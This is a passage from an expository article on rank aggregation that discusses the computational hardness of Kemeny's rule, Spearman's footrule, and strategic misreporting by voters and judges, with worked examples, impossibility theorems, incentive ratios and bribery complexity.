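Finding an optimal order remains NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 3, even with four voters. Dynamic programming over sets of alternatives still works, and took about 70 to 75 seconds for 18 alternatives, almost regardless of k. But the blocks of a Condorcet partition no longer divide the problem. Gilbert and colleagues found a substitute based on sets of three alternatives, which reduced the average time to less than a second when the ballots were fairly similar. Its blocks are not independent, because the best order within one depends on which alternatives are below it. For k ≥ 4, finding the analogous division is itself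 NP-hard.

The shortcuts for settling pairs are also weaker. Phung and Hamel showed that the three-quarters rule of Betzler and colleagues holds under the three-wise rule only with five or fewer alternatives. The shortcut they proposed instead settled about 47 percent of pairs with ten alternatives and 15 random ballots, and usually 60 to 90 percent in real elections and competitions.

### Spearman's footrule

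Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each alternative moves between two rankings. Between abcd and dcba, a and d each move three places and b and c each move one, so the distance is 8. The footrule's collective ranking minimizes the sum of its distances to all the ballots.

The main reason to use the Spearman footrule is speed. The penalty for putting an alternative in a given place does not depend on where the others go, so the task is to assign alternatives to places with the lowest total penalty. Durand (2026) explains in *Two NP-hard Extensions of the Spearman Footrule* that the standard Hungarian algorithm does this in polynomial time.

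The speed depends on every alternative taking up exactly one place. Durand considers a city scheduling new subway lines or cycle paths of different lengths, where a long project delays every later one. Minimizing the differences between the projects' completion times and those the voters proposed is NP-hard even with only three voters.

An alternative adds least to the footrule total when it is put at its median place, which is also where the old skating rule started. If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, every alternative's median place is its place in that ranking. The footrule therefore returns abcd for the sixty and forty voters, and gives the majority as much control as Kemeny's rule does.

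The footrule still fails the extended Condorcet criterion, as Baldiga and Green's example with 100 voters shows. Since 97 of them rank b second, putting b second adds only 3 to the total distance, while putting it first adds 97. The footrule therefore returns cba, with a total of 202, against 204 for abc and 292 for the Condorcet ranking bca, even though a majority prefers b to each of its rivals.

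As an approximation to Kemeny's rule, the footrule has a factor of 2. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance. The Borda rule's factor of 5 rests on the same two bounds. If f is the footrule's ranking and r is a Kemeny order, then

Kendall total of f ≤ footrule total of f ≤ footrule total of r ≤ 2 × Kendall total of r.

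The middle step holds because f has the smallest footrule total. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) uses the same inequalities for rankings that must also meet fairness constraints, to turn a factor-2 approximation for the footrule into a factor-4 approximation for the Kendall tau distance.

Someone who uses the footrule only for its speed can restore the extended criterion with local Kemenization, the insertion method of Dwork and colleagues. Applied to cba, the method moves b above c, because b beats c by 52–48, and leaves a last, because c beats a by 51–49. The result is bca, the Kemeny order.

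## When voters misreport their rankings

A voter who can guess how the others will vote may get a better result by submitting a ranking she does not believe in. This is called manipulation, and a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by it. A judge who sincerely overrates skaters from her own country is biased but is not manipulating the vote, because she still reports her honest opinion.

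### What counts as a gain

A voter who cares only about who comes first gains from misreporting her ranking if it makes an alternative she likes better win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win, every rule that always selects a single winner is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain this way. Kemeny's rule with a fixed way of breaking ties is not a dictatorship, so voters can sometimes manipulate it.

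A voter who cares about the whole ranking is usually assumed to prefer whichever outcome has the smaller Kendall tau distance from her own ranking. For example, a voter whose true ranking is abc prefers bac, at distance 1, to cab, at distance 2. This assumption fits Kemeny's rule, which minimizes the sum of the same distances.

The assumption can fail. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, adapt an example by Nishimura and Ok about a department that will hire the highest-ranked applicant still available. Under the assumption, a professor who ranks the applicants ABC is indifferent between BAC and ACB, since each reverses one pair. But BAC leads to a worse hire whenever A and B are both available, while ACB does so only when A is unavailable and B and C are both available. If the professor has no idea who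 will be available, ACB is the better ranking.

### A judge who makes a favourite win

In an example from Truchon, five judges rank six skaters:

| Judge | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABCEDF |
| 2 | BCADEF |
| 3 | BACEDF |
| 4 | DEABCF |
| 5 | DECAFB |

The majorities form the ranking ABCDEF, which is therefore the only Kemeny order. Judge 3's favourite, B, loses to A by 3–2 even with judge 3's vote. But A also beats C, D and E by 3–2 each, and judge 3 is in all three majorities. If judge 3 reports BCEDAF, those three skaters beat A instead, which creates the cycles A → B → C → A, A → B → D → A and A → B → E → A. Overruling A's one-vote win over B breaks all three cycles, so the only Kemeny order is now BCDEAF and B wins.

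Whether judge 3 has gained depends on what the judge wanted. The honest result differed from the judge's true ranking on two pairs (A and B, D and E). The new result differs on four, because A is now below C, D and E, and D is still above E. If judge 3 cares about the whole ranking, misreporting has made the result worse.

No false report could have helped such a judge. Whatever judge 3 submits, A beats B and D beats E, so no Kemeny order can have B directly above A or E directly above D. Each of the six rankings that differ from BACEDF on at most one pair has at least one of these features, so none of them can be a Kemeny order.

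The Borda rule is easier to manipulate in this example. Judge 3 only has to move A down two places and report BCEADF, which lowers A's score from 17 to 15, below B's 16. With that ballot, ABCDEF is still among the optimal orders under Kemeny's rule. Truchon quotes Borda's response to such worries: "My method should be used only with honest people."

Truchon considers it an open question whether Kemeny's rule is less manipulable than rules that award points for places. Truchon cites a study by Donald Saari, which found that among these rules, Borda's minimizes, or nearly minimizes, the chance that a small group can manipulate successfully, although a large coordinated group can do a lot of damage.

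### Why a manipulator needs a cycle

Truchon argues that the extended Condorcet criterion makes manipulation difficult. Suppose the number of voters is odd and the honest majorities form a ranking. A voter can reverse a majority only by withdrawing her support from it, since she can't add a second vote to a side she already supports. If the majorities still form a ranking after her false report, every pair whose order changes in the result changes against her true opinion, so she can gain only if her report creates a cycle.

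If there is already a cycle, she has more opportunities, but the blocks still limit them. If two alternatives are in different blocks both before and after her false report, the result follows the majority both times, so any change in their order is contrary to her true preference. She can gain only on pairs that share a block before or after the report. In the example, A to E end up in one block and F stays in last place.

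The amount of protection this gives depends on the margins. Nine of the 15 majorities in the example are 3–2, so one judge was enough to create the cycles. If every majority had a margin of at least 3, no single judge could have reversed any of them. In the Olympic competitions that had cycles, a manipulator would not have needed to create one.

### Getting closer to one's own ranking

Measured by distance, Judge 3 could not gain by misreporting, but some voters can. *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria* (Athanasoglou, 2014) gives an example with five voters who rank dcba, dacb, bdac, cbda and abcd. The only Kemeny order is bdac, which overrules c's 3–2 win over b and differs from the first voter's ranking on three pairs. If that voter swaps her top two alternatives and reports cdba, c beats d. Overruling a's 3–2 win over c now breaks the cycles with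 the least total disagreement, so the Kemeny order becomes cbda. This differs from her true ranking on only two pairs. It no longer places d above c, as she would like, but it does place c above both a and b.

The gain can be larger. In Athanasoglou's example with seven voters and six alternatives, a voter whose true ranking is bfdeca reports afbedc, with her least favourite alternative at the top. This reduces her disagreement with the result from six pairs to three.

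### Impossibility theorems

In 1992, Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken became the first to study manipulation in terms of this distance. They proved that, with four or more alternatives, no rule can meet three conditions together: every ranking is the result for some profile, no group of voters can gain by misreporting together, and the rule satisfies extrema independence, a technical condition about certain changes in extreme preferences. With an even number of voters, the impossibility holds even with a weaker version of extrema independence.

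Truchon infers from this theorem that all the skating rules are manipulable, but protection against groups is a much stronger requirement than protection against individuals. A group can manipulate Kemeny's rule even with three alternatives. Suppose two voters rank abc and one each ranks cba, cab and bca. The Kemeny orders are abc, bca and cab, and the tie-breaking rule selects bca. If the voter with cab and one of the voters with abc both report acb, that becomes the only Kemeny order. It differs from each of their true rankings on one pair, whereas bca differs on two.

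*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* considers rules that return exactly one strict ranking, treat all voters equally, and place x above y whenever all voters do. It proves that no such rule is strategyproof if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. In these cases, a single voter can sometimes misreport their ranking and get a result closer to their true one, as measured by Kendall tau distance.

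The proof starts with two small cases. With five alternatives and two voters, there are 14,400 profiles and 120 possible results. A computer translated the conditions into a formula with more than 59 million clauses and showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies them all. The case of four alternatives and four voters works the same way. The result extends to larger cases because a strategyproof rule for a larger case could be turned into one for a smaller case by adding extra alternatives in a fixed order at the bottom of every ballot, or by copying every voter the same number of times. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the whole argument.

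For an odd number of voters, the theorem needs a stronger condition. With at least five alternatives and three voters, no strategyproof rule treats voters equally and places x above y whenever all voters but one do. With four alternatives and three or five voters, some rules meet the original conditions. Athanasoglou and colleagues also found such a rule for four alternatives and two voters, but it places one designated alternative as low as unanimous preferences allow.

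We cannot weaken the condition that voters be treated equally to the condition that no voter is a dictator. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe "semi-dictator" rules, which copy one voter's ranking except at certain pairs of neighbouring places, where the other voters decide the order. With five alternatives, for example, the others could decide the order within the semi-dictator's top two and within the bottom two. These rules are strategyproof and follow unanimous preferences, but few committees would accept them.

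A second theorem in the 2026 paper does not assume that the rule treats voters equally. It shows that with at least four alternatives and at least nine voters, except possibly 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters, no strategyproof rule always returns the Condorcet ranking when one exists. For exactly four alternatives, a computer proof covers every number of voters from three upward. Truchon's extended criterion requires the Condorcet ranking whenever one exists, so no rule that meets it is strategyproof in these cases.

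The proof for nine voters uses the ballots cdba, badc, dbac, cbad, adcb, cadb, dcba, dabc and abcd. Here b beats a by 5–4, and the majorities contain a cycle. If the voter with badc swapped a and b, the majorities would form the ranking adcb, which disagrees with her true ranking on three pairs. A strategyproof rule must therefore return a ranking that disagrees with hers on at most three pairs when she votes honestly. Given four similar constraints from other voters, the only possible result is adcb. If the third voter reports dbca instead of his true ranking, dbac, the same reasoning shows that the result must be dcba. He gains by misreporting, because dcba disagrees with his true ranking on two pairs and adcb disagrees with it on three.

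### What Kemeny's rule does guarantee

Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed a weaker standard in 2014. A false report counts as successful only if the new result lies between the voter's true ranking and the result an honest report would give, which means it keeps every pairwise order those two rankings share. No false report succeeds in this sense under Kemeny's rule with a fixed tie-breaking order.

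The proof is short. Let t be the voter's true ranking, r the honest result, and s the result when she reports t′ instead. Write d for the Kendall tau distance and T(q) for the total distance of a ranking q to the other voters' ballots. Since r is a Kemeny order when she is honest,

T(s) − T(r) ≥ d(t, r) − d(t, s).

If s lies between t and r, the right side equals d(s, r). Since s is a Kemeny order after the false report,

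T(s) − T(r) ≤ d(t′, r) − d(t′, s) ≤ d(s, r),

where the last step is the triangle inequality. All these quantities must therefore be equal, so r and s tie both times. A fixed tie-breaking order would then select the same one both times, so s is r.

A voter who manipulates successfully therefore loses her preferred order on at least one pair where the honest result agreed with her, as the voter with dcba did on d and c. So no voter can obtain exactly her own ranking by misreporting it. A voter whose ranking is the reverse of the result cannot gain by misreporting, since every ranking lies between the two.

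According to Athanasoglou, the Borda and Copeland rules fail this standard. So does a refined version of the maximum-distance rule, which first minimizes the largest distance between any voter's ranking and the result, then the next largest. For the ballots bca, bca and abc, this refined rule returns bac. If one of the first two voters reports cba instead, it returns bca, her true ranking.

With three alternatives, Kemeny's rule can satisfy the full distance-based condition. Any fixed order of the six rankings works as a tie-breaker when the number of voters is odd, but some orders fail when it is even. Suppose the order puts cab first and its reverse, bac, second. For the ballots abc and cba, all six rankings tie and the result is cab, which disagrees with the first voter's ranking on two pairs. If she reports bac instead, the result is bac, which disagrees with her true ranking on only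 one pair. Breaking ties by a fixed list of the alternatives, such as alphabetical order, avoids this problem because the reverse of the list comes last.

### How much a voter can gain

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which misreporting can increase the number of pairs on which the result agrees with a voter's true ranking, taken over all profiles with a given number of alternatives. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

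For k ≥ 4 alternatives, the 2026 paper proves that the ratio of Kemeny's rule is at least

k(k−1)/2 − k

and at most k(k−1)/2. The upper bound holds because a voter who agrees with the result on no pair cannot gain, so a manipulator starts with at least one.

The lower bound comes from a tie between two very different rankings. With four alternatives, some profile has abcd and cadb as its only Kemeny orders, and the tie-breaker selects abcd. Adding one voter with dbca and another with the reverse, acbd, changes nothing because the two cancel out. The first voter's true ranking agrees with abcd only on the order of b and c. If she swaps those two and reports dcba, cadb moves ahead of abcd, and her true ranking agrees with cadb on two pairs. With ten alternatives, the same construction raises a voter's agreement from 1 pair to 35 out of 45.

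Of the other rules, only Minimal Compromise does better on this measure. Borda's ratio is infinite, because a voter who agrees with the result on nothing can still gain. The squared Kemeny rule reaches the maximum of k(k−1)/2. Minimal Compromise, which orders alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them, has a ratio of only k − 2, or 8 for ten alternatives. But it can let one voter override a large majority. If 99 voters rank abcd and one ranks dcba, it puts b and c above a, because the single opponent ranks a last.

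The ratio is also a poor guide to ordinary elections. It allows any number of voters and any profile, and it can be large just because the manipulator started with almost nothing. It does not measure how often such near-ties occur, which a committee would need to know.

### Whether hard computation protects the rule

Truchon claims that the complex computations in Kemeny's rule "certainly" make it harder to manipulate. This is doubtful for the competitions in the paper. NP-hardness matters as the number of alternatives grows, but a judge ranking six skaters has only 720 possible ballots and can compute the result of each. If the organisers can find the Kemeny order, a manipulator with the same software can too. She usually can't manipulate the result because she doesn't know the other ballots, which a faster computer wouldn't reveal.

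Research on bribery gives similar results. In *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, Jain and Thakur (2026) study a briber with a fixed budget who wants to reduce the total distance between a chosen ranking X and the ballots to a given number. They found polynomial-time methods for cases where the briber pays to change whole ballots, to swap neighbouring candidates one swap at a time, or to delete ballots. If every ballot costs the same to change, for instance, the briber replaces the ballots furthest from X with copies of X.

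But reducing the total distance of X does not necessarily make X the Kemeny order. Suppose three voters rank abc, two rank acb and one ranks cba, and the briber wants acb. Deleting the cba ballot reduces the total distance of acb from 5 to 3, but the Kemeny order is still abc. Deleting one abc ballot instead reduces the distance only to 4, but makes acb the Kemeny order.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether X can be made a Kemeny order by changing ballots within a budget is coNP-complete. But with a budget of zero, the question is whether X is already a Kemeny order, which is just as hard. The result therefore doesn't show that finding a good bribe is difficult when the organisers can check the outcome. Deciding whether deleting alternatives can make X optimal, or make a favourite win, belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder still. Jain and Thakur list the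 complexity of changing or deleting ballots to produce a particular winner as open.

Even a proof that manipulation is computationally hard in all these cases would apply only to worst-case profiles. An organiser worried about manipulation gets more protection from keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted, and from checking whether changing a single ballot could have reversed the majorities that decided the result. Kemeny's rule can also let a voter gain by not voting, and neither step prevents this.
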